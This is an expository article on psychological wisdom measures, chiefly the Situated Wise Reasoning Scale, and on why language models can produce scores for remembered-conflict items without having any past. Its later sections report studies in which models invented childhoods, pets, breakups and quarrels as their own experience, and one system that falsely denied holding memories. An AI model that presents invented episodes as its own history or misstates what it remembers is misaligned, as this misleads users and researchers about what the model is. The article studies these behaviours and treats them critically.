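# Wisdom measures that ask for a remembered conflict, and the invented answers of language models

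## Three ways to measure wisdom, and what a language model can remember

Psychologists began to study wisdom in earnest around 1980 and have since built many tests and questionnaires for it. Several of these measure wise reasoning, which is thinking about a social problem with intellectual humility, attention to other people's viewpoints, awareness that circumstances change, and a search for compromise. For some of the measures, respondents first recall a real conflict from their own lives and then rate how they reasoned during it. A large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to produce more text, can fill in such a questionnaire even though it has had no life from which to recall a conflict.

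*Wisdom, Bias, and Balance* (Brienza, Kung and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale (SWIS). Respondents think of a recent disagreement with a friend and rate, from 1 to 5, how well statements such as "Put myself in the other person's shoes" describe what they did at the time. If someone pasted the same instructions into a chat with a language model, it might reply that it fell out with its friend Daniel three weeks ago over a cancelled hiking trip, say that it tried to see his side, and rate itself 5 on that statement. Its ratings would add up to a score even though neither Daniel nor the hike existed. Models do invent pasts like this. In *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning* (Chen, 2026), a model replying to users who shared an experience and wanted one in return made up pets, a working-class childhood and a recent breakup.

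### Three families of measure

Global self-report is the easiest kind of measure to give. Respondents read general statements about themselves and rate how well each one fits. *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* (Glück and Weststrate, 2022) reviews the popular scales of this type, including the Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale, which has items like "Sometimes I feel a real compassion for everyone". Because the items don't refer to a particular event, respondents have to summarize years of their own behaviour. Brienza and colleagues argue that people do this with a bias in their own favour, especially when the quality is as flattering as wisdom. Glück and Weststrate add that wise people may rate themselves lower because they know their own blind spots better than others do.

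Global scales avoid one problem for language models, since they don't require a memory of a particular event. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) tried a similar approach with well-being. It adapted the 42-item Ryff scale, on which people rate themselves on matters such as autonomy and positive relations with others, to find out whether such a questionnaire makes sense for a model at all. Some global items still presuppose a life, however. The Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale, another popular wisdom measure, includes the item "I have had to make many important life decisions." A model's agreement with that item implies a past, as its description of a quarrel would, though more vaguely.

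In the Berlin Wisdom Paradigm, the researcher supplies a problem, typically one like that of a 15-year-old girl who wants to move out of her family home immediately. Respondents think aloud about what one could consider and do, and trained raters score their answers on five criteria, such as factual knowledge about the issue and recognition of uncertainty. The Wise-reasoning Paradigm works similarly with stories about personal or societal conflicts. Participants say how the situation might unfold, and why. Respondents in both need knowledge of life and the ability to reason with it on the spot, but they don't need to have experienced the situation themselves. They also don't rate themselves, which avoids errors in self-assessment.

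Supplied dilemmas are therefore the obvious place to start with a machine. *Imagining and building wise machines* (2024) proposes them as one basis for a benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI systems. Researchers would write new and detailed variants of the human tasks, and either people or other models would score the answers, but models would be used only if their scores converge. As in studies of people, training raters and scoring transcripts would take a lot of labour. Studies of people also raise the problem that someone who talks wisely about a stranger's daughter may not act wisely at home. Glück and Weststrate note that people reason more wisely about a problem when they imagine it as someone else's than as their own.

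Situation-anchored measures are meant to capture how people reason in their own lives. Respondents recall one real event and then rate how they reasoned during it. The main example is the SWIS. In the related MORE Life Experience Interview, participants also talk about difficult events in their own lives, but raters do the scoring. Brienza and colleagues describe the SWIS as a hybrid. It keeps the convenience of self-report but ties the report to one concrete episode, in the hope of leaving less room for a flattering general self-image.

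This is the most demanding of the families. The respondent must have been in a conflict, remember some of it and, because the ratings concern thoughts, have some access to how they were thinking at the time. Whether the conflict happened is rarely a concern with human respondents, because everyone has quarrelled with someone. A language model has had no such conflict, so it has no episode to remember and no thinking from that episode to report.

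Giving the model a measure from another family would probably not be a good substitute, because people's scores on one wisdom measure are a poor guide to their scores on another. Glück and Weststrate report that correlations between wisdom measures seldom exceed .30, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Even two global scales, the Three-Dimensional and the Self-Assessed, correlated at only .26 in one study.

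The same researchers found a very different pattern in their own work on life stories. Participants talked about a serious conflict and another difficult event from their past, and independent raters scored the transcripts by the criteria of four theories of wisdom. The ratings for the four theories correlated at between .70 and .80. Glück and Weststrate take this as a sign that the theories describe facets of one thing, which appear together when people talk about real challenges. Some of the agreement may arise because all four sets of ratings were based on the same transcripts. Still, the result helps to explain why wisdom researchers value remembered events and would be reluctant to stop asking about them.

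### What a model has in place of a past

A language model draws its answers from what it learned in training and from the text it is currently given. *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a tutorial from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses the term parametric memory for what the model learned in training. This knowledge is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and is a side effect of learning to predict text. People wrote most of that text, and the conflicts in it are theirs or their characters', not the model's.

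Companies may, however, also train on conversations with their own models. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* states that OpenAI may use chats from personal accounts to improve its models if the user leaves a certain setting on. A new model's parameters might therefore carry some trace of a conversation with an earlier model. But training blends that conversation with all the other data, so the new model would be unlikely to remember it as an episode from a particular time.

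The context window is all the text a model can read while it produces an answer, including the answer so far. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory. In current flagship Claude models, it holds up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words), or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. If the user and the model disagreed ten messages ago, the disagreement is in the window and the model can refer back to it. When a conversation nearly fills the window, the software may have the model write a summary to replace the original, which can lose details. A new conversation contains nothing from the old one unless another part of the product adds it.

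Some products put information from earlier sessions into the model's context. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, keeps a file of the model's notes from earlier sessions and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of it. Anthropic says the notes cover things like build commands, patterns in the code and mistakes to avoid. ChatGPT can draw on saved details, past chats, files and connected email, though OpenAI warns that ChatGPT does not retain every detail of every conversation.

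Such a store mostly holds information about the user. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined how faithfully ChatGPT's stored memories reflect what users had told it, and one of its sample entries records that the user describes their hair as looking like a basket of bananas. This can mislead anyone who tries out a wisdom questionnaire in an ordinary account. If the store contains a quarrel with a friend, the quarrel is probably the user's, and a model that reports it as its own is giving someone else's memory. A log of the model's own exchanges, however, may hold a disagreement in which the model took part.

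Psychologists separate episodic memory, which is memory for particular events a person has lived through, from semantic memory, which is general knowledge. A language model has a great deal of general knowledge about quarrels, learned from text. It can describe how they start, which remarks people regret and how apologies tend to go. This knowledge is enough to write a convincing quarrel with Daniel. It is also enough to work out what a wise person would have done in it, which is a good part of why the score is so hard to interpret.

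### Confabulation, lying and ordinary error

A story like the one about Daniel is usually called a confabulation, a false account that someone presents as memory or self-knowledge without intending to deceive. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* recounts that Korsakoff first described confabulation in patients with amnesia. In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti (2017) describes Henry, a man with frontal brain damage who had been married for 30 years but said it was four months. When someone asked how he could then have four children, he said they were adopted.

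Henry was not lying, because he believed what he said. For Bortolotti, a person who reports something he knows to be untrue is deceiving, not confabulating. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) makes a similar distinction for language models, and counts a false answer as a lie when the model knows the true one and has a stated or implied incentive to give a different one.

A model confabulates when it presents something invented as its own experience. If it gives the wrong year for a treaty, it has made an ordinary factual error about the world. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses the term differently, applying "confabulation" to any answer that stays wrong under every change to the prompt and the sampling settings, for example because the training data lacked the information. By that definition, the wrong treaty year could also be a confabulation.

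Models' invented quarrels resemble clinical confabulations in more than name. According to *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, most confabulations in patients consist of habits, repeated events or over-learned information that the patient mistakes for one specific episode. A quarrel put together from general knowledge of quarrels fits that description rather well. Such accounts are also plausible. One patient waiting for a brain scan told the radiologist that he had come to the hospital with a friend, and that the friend's neurologist had noticed that he had problems as well. The friend did not exist, but the radiologist suspected nothing. Unlike the radiologist, someone reading a model's account of a quarrel knows beforehand that it is invented, and should not treat its vividness as evidence that the quarrel happened.

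Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, thinks a confabulation can be true. A patient who has no access to the facts of his life might still state his age correctly by chance. In Bernecker's view, an account is a confabulation if the past experience did not cause it in the right way. For Daniel, testing for falsity and testing for the right cause give the same result. The results differ if a model did disagree with a user last week, cannot read that conversation now, and happens to describe one very like it. Bernecker would still deny that this is a memory, and for purposes of measurement that seems right, because ratings of the described quarrel would provide no information about the real one.

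The hardest part of the definition to apply to a model is "without intent to deceive". It is unclear whether a model in any sense believes in Daniel or treats the instructions as an invitation to write fiction. Chen calls the behaviour self-confabulation but also classes it as deception, which Bortolotti's account of confabulation rules out. Chen's main argument, that a model "has no autobiography" and so any personal past it offers must be fabricated, does not depend on what the model believes. On that basis, one can call the quarrel with Daniel an invented episode, a conflict that a model describes as its own past although nothing of the kind happened to it, without deciding whether the model believes it.

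### What the score is supposed to measure

Suppose that the model's ratings of its quarrel average 4.6 out of 5. In testing theory, the construct is the attribute a test is meant to measure, in this case wise reasoning. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting the score as a measure of the construct. If someone who reads only Portuguese takes an English vocabulary test, they will get a score, quite possibly the same low score every time, but it won't show how many words they know. The usual interpretation of the score doesn't hold for this person, even though the test is the same.

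The validity evidence for the SWIS comes from people, more than four thousand of them in the work of Brienza and colleagues, whose ratings were based on real events. Even under those conditions, wisdom is hard to measure because, as Glück and Weststrate point out, there are no clear external criteria for who is wise. Support for a measure therefore has to come indirectly, from how its scores relate to other things. We can't tell from human data whether those relations hold for models.

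When a person rates a remembered quarrel, the rating is at best a report of how they thought at the time. The model's score of 4.6 cannot be such a report, because the model invented the quarrel with Daniel and there was no thinking to report. The score may still reflect something about the model, perhaps its knowledge of what wise people do or a tendency to describe itself favorably. These are different attributes, and each would need its own evidence.

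## How the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale uses a remembered conflict

People who fill in the SWIS pick a conflict, go back over its details, and only then judge their own reasoning.

### From memory to ratings

Brienza and colleagues asked respondents to recall a difficult situation from the past few months with a friend or someone at work. It had to be a single disagreement rather than a recurring problem, presumably because ratings of a repeated quarrel would again summarize many occasions.

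*Situated Wise Reasoning Scale (SWIS)* (Grossmann, 2019) contains the full form in German. In the event reconstruction, a guided recall of details, respondents think of the last difficult situation they had with a close friend, whether or not they caused it, and picture who was involved and what happened. They then say when it began, on which day of the week and at what time of day, where they were, what they were doing, and whether the other person was a man or a woman. They use a text box to describe the thoughts and feelings that came to mind.

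Respondents can tick a box to say they no longer remember the weekday or the time of day of the conflict, but there is no box for having had no conflict.

Next, participants read that none of the statements they will rate is good or bad in itself, that accuracy matters, and that their answers are anonymous. These assurances should make them less inclined to flatter themselves. They then rate 21 statements under the stem "While this situation was unfolding, I did the following", from 1 (not at all) through 3 (somewhat) to 5 (very much).

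Suppose that a respondent called Marta remembers an argument with her friend Ines, who had borrowed money and not paid it back. Marta wanted to settle the matter and tried to understand why Ines hadn't paid. She hardly doubted that she was in the right, though, and gave little thought to how the argument would look to anyone else. Her ratings might be these:

| Facet | Sample statement | Marta's ratings | Average |
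|---|---|---|---|
| Other people's perspectives | "Made an effort to take the other person's perspective" | 4, 3, 4, 3 | 3.5 |
| Change and multiple outcomes | "Looked for different solutions as the situation evolved" | 2, 3, 4, 3 | 3.0 |
| Intellectual humility | "Double-checked whether my opinion on the situation might be incorrect" | 2, 2, 1, 3 | 2.0 |
| Search for compromise | "Tried my best to find a way to accommodate both of us" | 4, 4, 3, 5, 4 | 4.0 |
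| Outsider's viewpoint | "Wondered what I would think if I was somebody else watching the situation" | 1, 2, 1, 2 | 1.5 |

The simplest score is the average of the five facet averages: (3.5 + 3.0 + 2.0 + 4.0 + 1.5) / 5 = 2.8. This gives each facet the same weight, even though compromise has five statements and the others have four. In a sample of 300 adults, Brienza and colleagues found a mean of 2.94 and a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the mean) of 0.75. Marta's 2.8 is therefore close to average. The 4.6 that a model might give itself for the quarrel with Daniel would be more than two standard deviations above the mean.

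For most of their analyses, the researchers instead used principal component analysis, which weights the five facet averages by how strongly they vary together in the sample. The resulting score shows where a person stands relative to the other respondents, with the average person at zero, so nobody could calculate it for Marta alone or for a single set of answers from a model. The main results were the same with simple averages.

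Only a few of the statements describe something Ines could have noticed, such as Marta trying to tell her what the two of them had in common. Most of the others describe what Marta was thinking, and her memory is the only evidence for those.

### Why the ratings refer to one event

People responding to global statements have to sum up years of behaviour. Rudnev, Rodriguez de la Rosa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring intellectual humility through situated behavior* that, to say accurately how open they generally are to being wrong, people would have to remember every occasion when the evidence went against them, judge how they behaved each time, and combine those judgments into a single number. People can't do this, so they probably rely on what sounds proper or on the few occasions that come to mind. Oakes, Brienza and colleagues add in *Wise reasoning* that the researcher doesn't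 know which occasions these were, and that a different set might have led to a different answer.

Besides wise people who underrate themselves, there may be arrogant people who sincerely believe they are open to correction. Rudnev and colleagues call this the humility paradox. In the worst case, the least humble respondents would get the highest scores on a global scale. Respondents should be less likely to misjudge whether they listened to a particular person last Tuesday.

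The reconstruction step comes from survey research by Daniel Kahneman, Norbert Schwarz and others on how to ask people about their daily experience. Questions about what, where, when and how help people recall further details of an episode. According to Brienza and colleagues, describing how an event unfolded, rather than why it happened, helps people relive it. They also cite evidence that reports after a reconstruction can come close to what people say when researchers contact them during the day itself. The best-known version of the method covers a single day, but SWIS respondents may go back several months, and it isn't clear how much of the accuracy remains after that long.

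### Evidence from human respondents

Brienza and colleagues tested the scale on 4,463 people in ten samples. Most were online workers in the United States or students in Canada. The last sample had 300 people, about half of them British or Irish.

The scale was highly reliable in the sense that people who rated one statement highly tended to rate the others highly too. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of this internal consistency, was .91 to .94 in the last sample, out of a maximum of 1. A model with five facets under one general factor also fitted the answers better than the alternatives the researchers compared, which had one, two, six or seven facets. The paper's published correction, which concerns this part of the work, added a clarifying note and further factor analyses to the online supplement. It mentions no change to the statements or to the results that follow.

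To compare self-ratings with someone else's judgment, the researchers asked one sample of about 200 respondents to write down their thoughts on the 2014 conflict over Crimea and rate how they had reasoned while writing. Two trained raters then scored the texts. Higher self-ratings went with higher scores from the raters, but the link was weak (a regression coefficient of .19), and the humility statements by themselves did not reliably predict the raters' scores. Nobody scored the remembered quarrels or asked the friend for their side. The researchers suggest strengthening the method with ratings by people who know the respondent.

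The main evidence for tying ratings to a remembered event comes from the results on bias. Respondents filled in two scales that detect answers that flatter the respondent. One measures self-deception, which is overconfidence in oneself, such as agreeing that "I never regret my decisions". The other measures impression management, which is claiming improbably good behaviour, such as never covering up a mistake. The table shows how both correlate with three kinds of wisdom score.

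| Wisdom measure | Self-deception | Impression management |
|---|---|---|
| SWIS, about a remembered conflict | −.05 | .07 |
| Three global wisdom scales | .17 to .36 | .22 to .40 |
| SWIS statements reworded as general habits | .17 | .30 |

Based on squared correlations, impression management shares about half a percent of its variance with the SWIS and 9 percent with the reworded statements. People who scored high on the global scales showed more of the bias blind spot, the belief that other people are more biased than oneself, but SWIS scores were unrelated to it.

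The global scales differ from the SWIS in content, which could explain their stronger links to bias. For the reworded version in the last row of the table, Brienza and colleagues turned SWIS statements into descriptions of general habits, such as watching for ways things might change over time. The links to bias returned among the 501 students who completed this version. The researchers conclude that bias stays low because people reconstruct a concrete situation, not because of the content of the statements.

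That is plausible, but the two groups differed in other ways. The SWIS figures come from about 700 online workers who rated 21 statements from 1 to 5. The students rated their agreement with 13 statements from 1 to 6 and took a much shorter version of the bias measures. The shorter impression-management scale was less reliable (.66 against .76), but lower reliability normally weakens a correlation, so this difference is unlikely to have produced the result. The difference between students and online workers might have contributed to it. Randomly assigning people from one pool to the two versions would have settled the matter. The existing comparison also doesn't separate the effect of having an event in mind from the effect of the questions about where and when. A third group that recalled an event without reconstructing it could have separated the two.

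The ratings may also be inaccurate even if their correlation with these bias scales is low. Someone who doesn't generally flatter themselves may still misremember one quarrel, and the scales would not detect it.

### How consistent people are

People's SWIS scores are only modestly consistent, which suggests that the scale does not measure a fixed trait. When 290 people returned after at least two years and again recalled a conflict, their two scores correlated at .48. In the last sample, respondents rated two conflicts in one sitting, and the scores correlated at only .29.

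Agreement was higher across two years than across half an hour, perhaps because people in the two-year study, who could choose any conflict, chose similar ones both times. In the half-hour study, the survey software made people switch to another kind of relationship, for instance from a friend to a family member. Agreement across the two conflicts on individual facets ranged from .16 for compromise to .45 for the outsider's viewpoint.

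The practical consequence is that one conflict says rather little about how wisely a person reasons in general. A standard result, the Spearman–Brown formula, gives the reliability of an average over *k* episodes when single episodes correlate at *r*:

reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The reliability of an average over three episodes is .73 if *r* is .48 and .55 if *r* is .29. With the lower *r*, reaching .70 would take about six episodes. Brienza and colleagues recommend three conflicts of at least two kinds as a compromise between accuracy and effort.

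People reported wiser reasoning in conflicts with friends than in conflicts at work, and in conflicts they considered more serious. The same respondent scored higher for the more serious of two conflicts, but people with higher average scores did not see their conflicts as more serious in general. A global scale could not have detected this difference because it gives each person a single score that isn't tied to a particular conflict.

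### Links to conduct and goals

High scorers were somewhat more cooperative (a correlation of .17) in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by exploiting the other but both do better if they cooperate than if they exploit each other. The choices didn't affect anyone's payment, so they show intentions more than behaviour.

The SWIS was more strongly linked to a measure the researchers call balance. Respondents rated how important it had been to them, during the recalled conflict, to influence the other person and to adjust to them. The researchers calculated balance as the average of the two ratings minus the difference between them. Someone who rated influence 4 and adjustment 2 would get 3 − 2 = 1, while someone who rated both at 3 would get 3. Adding the SWIS to an analysis that already included the three global scales explained a further 12 percent of the variance in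 balance. Higher scores on two of the global scales predicted less balance.

This supports the theory that wisdom involves weighing one's own interests against other people's. However, each respondent gave both the SWIS ratings and the goal ratings in one sitting, about the same quarrel. Respondents who had come to remember themselves as fair-minded in the quarrel would produce the same link between the two sets of ratings.

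### Which results need a real event

Some of these findings would still hold if the respondents had invented their conflicts, but others would lose their meaning. The grouping below is an inference from how the researchers obtained each result.

| Result | Does it need a real event? |
|---|---|
| Internal consistency and the five facets | No. Anyone who understands which statements belong together can produce the pattern. |
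| Agreement with trained raters | It needs actual thinking, but not a remembered quarrel. Respondents rated what they had just written. |
| Weak links to self-deception and impression management | Yes, if a concrete memory is what restrains flattering answers. |
| Correlations of .48 and .29 between conflicts | Yes. For invented conflicts they would show how alike two stories are. |
| Higher scores for friends and for serious conflicts | Yes. Otherwise they would show how people think one reasons in such cases. |
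| Link to balanced goals | Yes. The goals are those the person had in the same conflict. |
| Link to cooperation | Partly. The game stands apart from the quarrel, but the score only describes past reasoning if there was some. |

The first row has some direct support, because the facets were much the same when respondents rated their reasoning about Crimea, a conflict that was not their own. High internal consistency is also the easiest result to obtain from a language model, and it would not show whether the model had an event to report.

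### Interviews and diaries

Other researchers have studied lived events without using the SWIS. Oakes and colleagues describe an Austrian study in which researchers advertised in newspapers and on the radio for nominations of especially wise people, and refused self-nominations. The nominees and a comparison group of similar age talked on several days about difficult experiences from their past. The researchers analysed their answers for various aspects of wisdom. Scores for the different aspects agreed well with one another (.70), but the nominees' answers on different days agreed much less (.30). Even people considered wise seem to be wiser about some parts of their lives than others.

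Although someone else does the scoring, the participant still chooses what to tell, and the events may be decades old.

Diaries shorten the delay between an event and a person's report of it. Grossmann, Gerlach and Denissen (2016) used them in *Wise Reasoning in the Face of Everyday Life Challenges*. As Oakes and colleagues explain, adults in Berlin picked the most challenging situation of the day on each of nine days, reconstructed it and answered questions about their reasoning. Wise reasoning on one day correlated with wise reasoning on another at only .20 on average. People reasoned more wisely in social situations than in others. Wiser reasoning about a particular event was associated with more positive emotions and more forgiveness, but people's general level of wise reasoning had few such associations.

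Both methods, like the SWIS, get much of their information from differences between events reported by the same person. Oakes and colleagues estimate that 66 to 94 percent of the variance in wise reasoning is within persons.

### A newer measure of intellectual humility

The measure by Rudnev and colleagues applies the same approach to one facet. Participants recall three recent disagreements: one of their choice, one in which they turned out to be wrong and one in which they turned out to be right. For each, they say who it was with, when and where it happened and what they were thinking. They then answer yes or no to whether they did each of six things, such as listening carefully. For each yes, they also say whether they did it somewhat or very much.

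The team chose this format so that the measure would work in rural Honduras, where many participants had little schooling and found numerical ratings difficult. In 30 preliminary interviews there, people also found it easier to recall situations from their own lives than to respond to hypothetical ones. The main studies included 357 English speakers and 236 Spanish speakers online in the United States, and 2,567 people in person in 136 Honduran villages.

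In all three groups, people reported the most humility when they had been wrong and the least when they had been right. Differences within persons, rather than between them, accounted for 74 percent of the variance in the English-speaking sample and 81 percent in the Spanish-speaking one, the range given in the paper's abstract. The paper's discussion mistakenly applies that range to every sample, but the figure in Honduras was only 56 percent. The researchers suggest several reasons for the lower figure, including the face-to-face interviews and a more structured rural life.

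The English-speaking participants also completed the SWIS about the disagreement they had chosen freely. Their humility in that disagreement correlated with all five SWIS facets, most strongly with considering other viewpoints (.53), but their humility in the other two disagreements did not. If both questionnaires had only measured how people like to see themselves, the correlations should have appeared for all three disagreements. This is probably the best available evidence that SWIS ratings depend on the event, though the same result would also be expected from people who tell a consistent story about each disagreement.

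### Problems that remain with human respondents

Letting people choose their own conflict makes the ratings personal, but no two respondents answer about the same thing. In the Honduran villages, women reported less humility than men, largely because they had recalled different disagreements. Women were more likely to think of one with somebody of lower status, often their own children, while men more often thought of friends, colleagues or superiors. Both sexes reported more humility towards people above them. Once Rudnev and colleagues took the other person's status into account, the difference between women and men was no longer significant.

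The same doubt applies to other comparisons between groups. Oakes and colleagues report a study in which Americans of higher social class scored lower on the SWIS. Richer people may recall different kinds of quarrel, but that probably doesn't fully explain the result. A second study, scored by observers, found that people with a high-school education reasoned more wisely about interpersonal problems than college graduates did, and studies of that type normally give participants the problem. Still, researchers can't use a single set of SWIS scores to distinguish a wise person from one who recalled an easy quarrel.

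Another weakness is that all 21 SWIS statements describe wise conduct, so someone who gives everything a 5 gets the highest possible score. The first draft had nine statements that pointed the other way, but Brienza and colleagues dropped them because the negative wording made answers to them cluster together. The newer humility measure kept two such statements, including one about thinking that one's own opinion was worth more. Someone who agrees with all six of the measure's statements contradicts themselves, and Rudnev and colleagues used such patterns to estimate a general tendency to give high ratings. This tendency correlated with the five SWIS facets at between .23 and .32, which for three of the facets is about as strong as their correlation with humility itself. The SWIS may therefore partly measure a habit of agreeing.

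In *Can we measure practical wisdom?*, the philosopher Jason Swartwood raises an objection that would hold even if every memory were perfect. He compares wisdom with expertise in chess, where researchers can find out which abilities make an expert because they know who wins. Early research, for example, did not find that experts thought further ahead than novices, even though doing so sounds like a mark of expertise. Wisdom has no agreed equivalent of winning, so it is hard to show that the habits on a questionnaire lead to good decisions. Swartwood thinks measures like the SWIS may at best identify some things a wise person needs, much as a test of the rules of chess would identify something an expert player needs.

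Marta scored low for humility, but if Ines really did owe the money and had no excuse, it isn't obvious that a wiser person would have doubted it more. The score's links to cooperation and balanced goals partly answer this objection, since they relate the score to something other than itself, but they don't show that Marta should have acted differently. Brienza and colleagues acknowledge that wise reasoning, as they define it, may do harm in some situations.

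Finally, the method relies on respondents having an event in mind. The reconstruction questions are a rough check on this. In the two online studies, Rudnev and colleagues removed 280 of 637 participants and 298 of 534 because their written answers made no sense and probably came from bots or careless workers. Asked who the disagreement was with, one participant answered "Good study". The check works because these participants could not describe an event or did not bother to. A language model would pass the check because it can supply a friend, a place and a weekday that fit together.

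## What models answer when asked for a conflict of their own

No published study appears to have given the SWIS to a language model, so it is not known how often a model would invent a friend when told to recall a conflict. The nearest evidence is indirect and comes from studies in which models talked about childhoods, pets or careers, and from AI systems that reported meetings and visits that never took place.

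### Four possible replies

If a researcher pastes the SWIS instructions unchanged into a chat, the model may reject the premise and write that it is an AI system and has never quarrelled with a friend. It may invent an episode, such as the one about Daniel and the hike. It may skip the story and return 21 numbers. Or it may use something from the current conversation, such as the user's complaint a few messages earlier that the model's summary of a contract was unfair to one side.

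A reply can combine a disclaimer with an invented memory. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) had ten models write questions whose answers might help them recognize their own output, similar to a bank's security questions. One question, written by GPT-3.5, asked for a vivid childhood memory that still brings joy. GPT-3.5 answered its own question with an account of running through the sprinklers with its siblings on hot summer days. Llama 3 70B said it had no childhood memories, then offered a fictional one, also about running through sprinklers with siblings.

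Claude 3 Opus often did something similar in that study. It said that as an AI system it couldn't help, and then continued, "However, let's assume that...". If a model answered the SWIS this way, it would produce a disclaimer, a story and 21 ratings. Software that collected only the ratings would store the same data as if the model had presented the story as true.

These examples don't show how common disclaimers were in 2024, because Davidson and colleagues discarded answers that named a model or its maker, as disclaimers often do.

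A model is most likely to reply without describing an episode when the instructions ask only for numbers, which researchers may prefer because they are easy to process. A person who gives only numbers has probably still thought of a quarrel, but a model's numbers don't show whether it based them on a particular conflict. Asking the model afterwards which conflict it used won't settle this, since it can invent one to fit the ratings it has already given.

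### What an administrator has to record

Classifying a reply requires knowing what the model could read when writing it, including the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions, placed before the conversation), any stored memories, the earlier messages and the exact wording of the questionnaire. It also requires the full reply and any reasoning text the model wrote before answering, because a conflict may appear only in one of these.

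| Reply | What it might look like | What the record has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of a past | "I haven't had disagreements with friends" | Whether the context held an earlier disagreement that the model overlooked |
| Invented episode | The quarrel with Daniel | No such event in the context or in any log of the model's earlier work |
| Ratings alone | 4, 5, 4, 5 and so on | No conflict in the reply or in the reasoning text, and whether the instructions allowed one |
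| Event from the conversation | "You thought my summary was unfair" | The messages in question, and who wrote them |

A system can be wrong when it denies having memories. *My system denied having memories even though they were*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a system whose context contained messages from previous conversations, each labelled with the channel and the speaker. In one call, the system said it had no memory of conversations before the current session. A reader without a copy of the context could not have told that this was false. A search of 88 calls that contained such memories found this denial and one false alarm. One denial in 88 is a lower bound, because the search may have missed others with different wording.

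Results also need to include denials. Suppose a researcher runs the questionnaire 100 times, gets 60 denials and 40 invented episodes, and calculates an average of 4.6 from the 40. If the researcher treats the denials as missing data, the model's score appears to be 4.6, even though most of its replies were that the question didn't apply to it. A rule like the one Rudnev and colleagues used to screen out senseless answers would remove a model's accurate replies and keep the invented ones.

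### How often one model invented a past

Chen gives the most direct count of invented pasts, in a study mainly about whether models present themselves as a user's only source of support. The first count found almost none. Chen attributes this to the dialogues, in which users sought to rely more and more on the model but did not invite it to talk about itself. Invented pasts became common in new material where a user shared a concrete experience and asked the model to do the same.

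| Material and instructions | Turns with an invented past |
|---|---|
| User seeks reliance, with no invitation to share | about 0% |
| User shares an experience and invites one in return | 39% in the reasoning text, 36% in the reply |
| Same kind of material, plain assistant prompt | 22% |
| Same kind of material, with an instruction that the model has no past | 1%, down from 39% |

The figures for the reasoning text and the reply are close, so the model was not inventing a past in its reasoning and then leaving it out of the reply. The higher figure presumably came from a prompt that gave the model a role, but the figure was still 22 percent under a plain prompt. Chen concludes that the behaviour is a tendency of the model and not just obedience to a role. The drop to 1 percent seems to depend on what the added instruction said, since an unrelated rule did not have this effect.

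These percentages are weak evidence about other models. The paper describes the tested system only as "a reasoning model" and doesn't give the number of dialogues or turns behind the rates. The 19 paired dialogues it mentions belong to a separate, inconclusive analysis of whether invented pasts make users more dependent. It reports how well human raters agreed on its main measure, but not on the count of invented pasts.

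The significance test allows a rough guess at the minimum number of turns. McNemar's test compares paired yes-or-no results, here presumably the same turns with and without the no-past instruction, and depends only on the pairs that differ. Chen's threshold of *p* < 0.0001 requires at least 15 differing pairs, because 2 × 0.5¹⁵ is about 0.00006 and 2 × 0.5¹⁴ is slightly too large. If those 15 make up the 38 percentage points between 39 and 1, there were at least 40 or so turns. With only 40 turns, an observed 22 percent would be compatible with a true rate from about 12 to 37 percent, and the range would be wider if several turns came from the same dialogue.

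The fall from 39 to 1 percent is large enough to hold despite this uncertainty. For the SWIS, the 22 percent is probably more relevant, since most researchers would use a plain prompt. The rate on the SWIS could be higher, because the scale asks for an event outright, while a user who shares a story may ask less directly. It could also be lower, because a questionnaire looks like a test, and a model might be more careful in a test than with someone who has just told it about a bereavement.

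### Questions about childhood and questions from Reddit

*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of better-known models, introduced AnthroBench, a test for 14 kinds of human-like behaviour in conversation. One is personal history, meaning claims about childhood memories, life events, milestones and physical location. The researchers wrote 120 questions, such as "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?", and had a model adapt each to eight situations, including planning a trip and recovering from burnout. Gemini 1.5 Pro then played the user in 960 five-turn dialogues with each of four models from 2024: Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large.

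Three models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet again, then judged all 4,800 messages from each tested model, and a behaviour counted as present if at least two of them found it. People who rated a sample of the messages agreed more about personal history than about any of the other 12 behaviours they rated. Their agreement on it was still modest by the usual standards, with a Krippendorff's alpha of .616, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

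The paper shows how often each model claimed a personal history only in a chart, without percentages in the text. According to the text, all four models had similar profiles. They expressed empathy and validation much more often than they claimed to be a person (apart from using words like "I"). Even an exact percentage could mislead, because only 30 of the 120 questions were aimed at claims of personhood, which include relationships and sentience as well as personal history. At most 240 of each model's 960 dialogues opened with a question about the model's past, so the overall rate could be low even if the rate in those dialogues was much higher.

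One sample reply resembles a set of SWIS answers more closely than any childhood memory does. A user who gets anxious at parties asks how the model deals with uncomfortable situations. The model answers that it has found deep breaths helpful, sometimes sets itself a small goal and will step outside for a few minutes if things get overwhelming. It mentions no particular party. The model claims to have behaved sensibly in the past without any event to support the claim, and the 21 SWIS ratings would amount to the same kind of claim if it gave them without an episode.

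AnthroBench is also relevant to the order of the SWIS questions. A message was more likely to contain human-like behaviour if the previous one did. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that rare claims, once made, may set a pattern for the rest of the conversation. If so, a model that names a friend in answer to the first question of an event reconstruction would probably go on to supply the weekday and the place. But the simulated users had instructions to stick to their opening question, and a user who keeps asking about childhood would produce the same run of claims even if the model's earlier answers had no influence.

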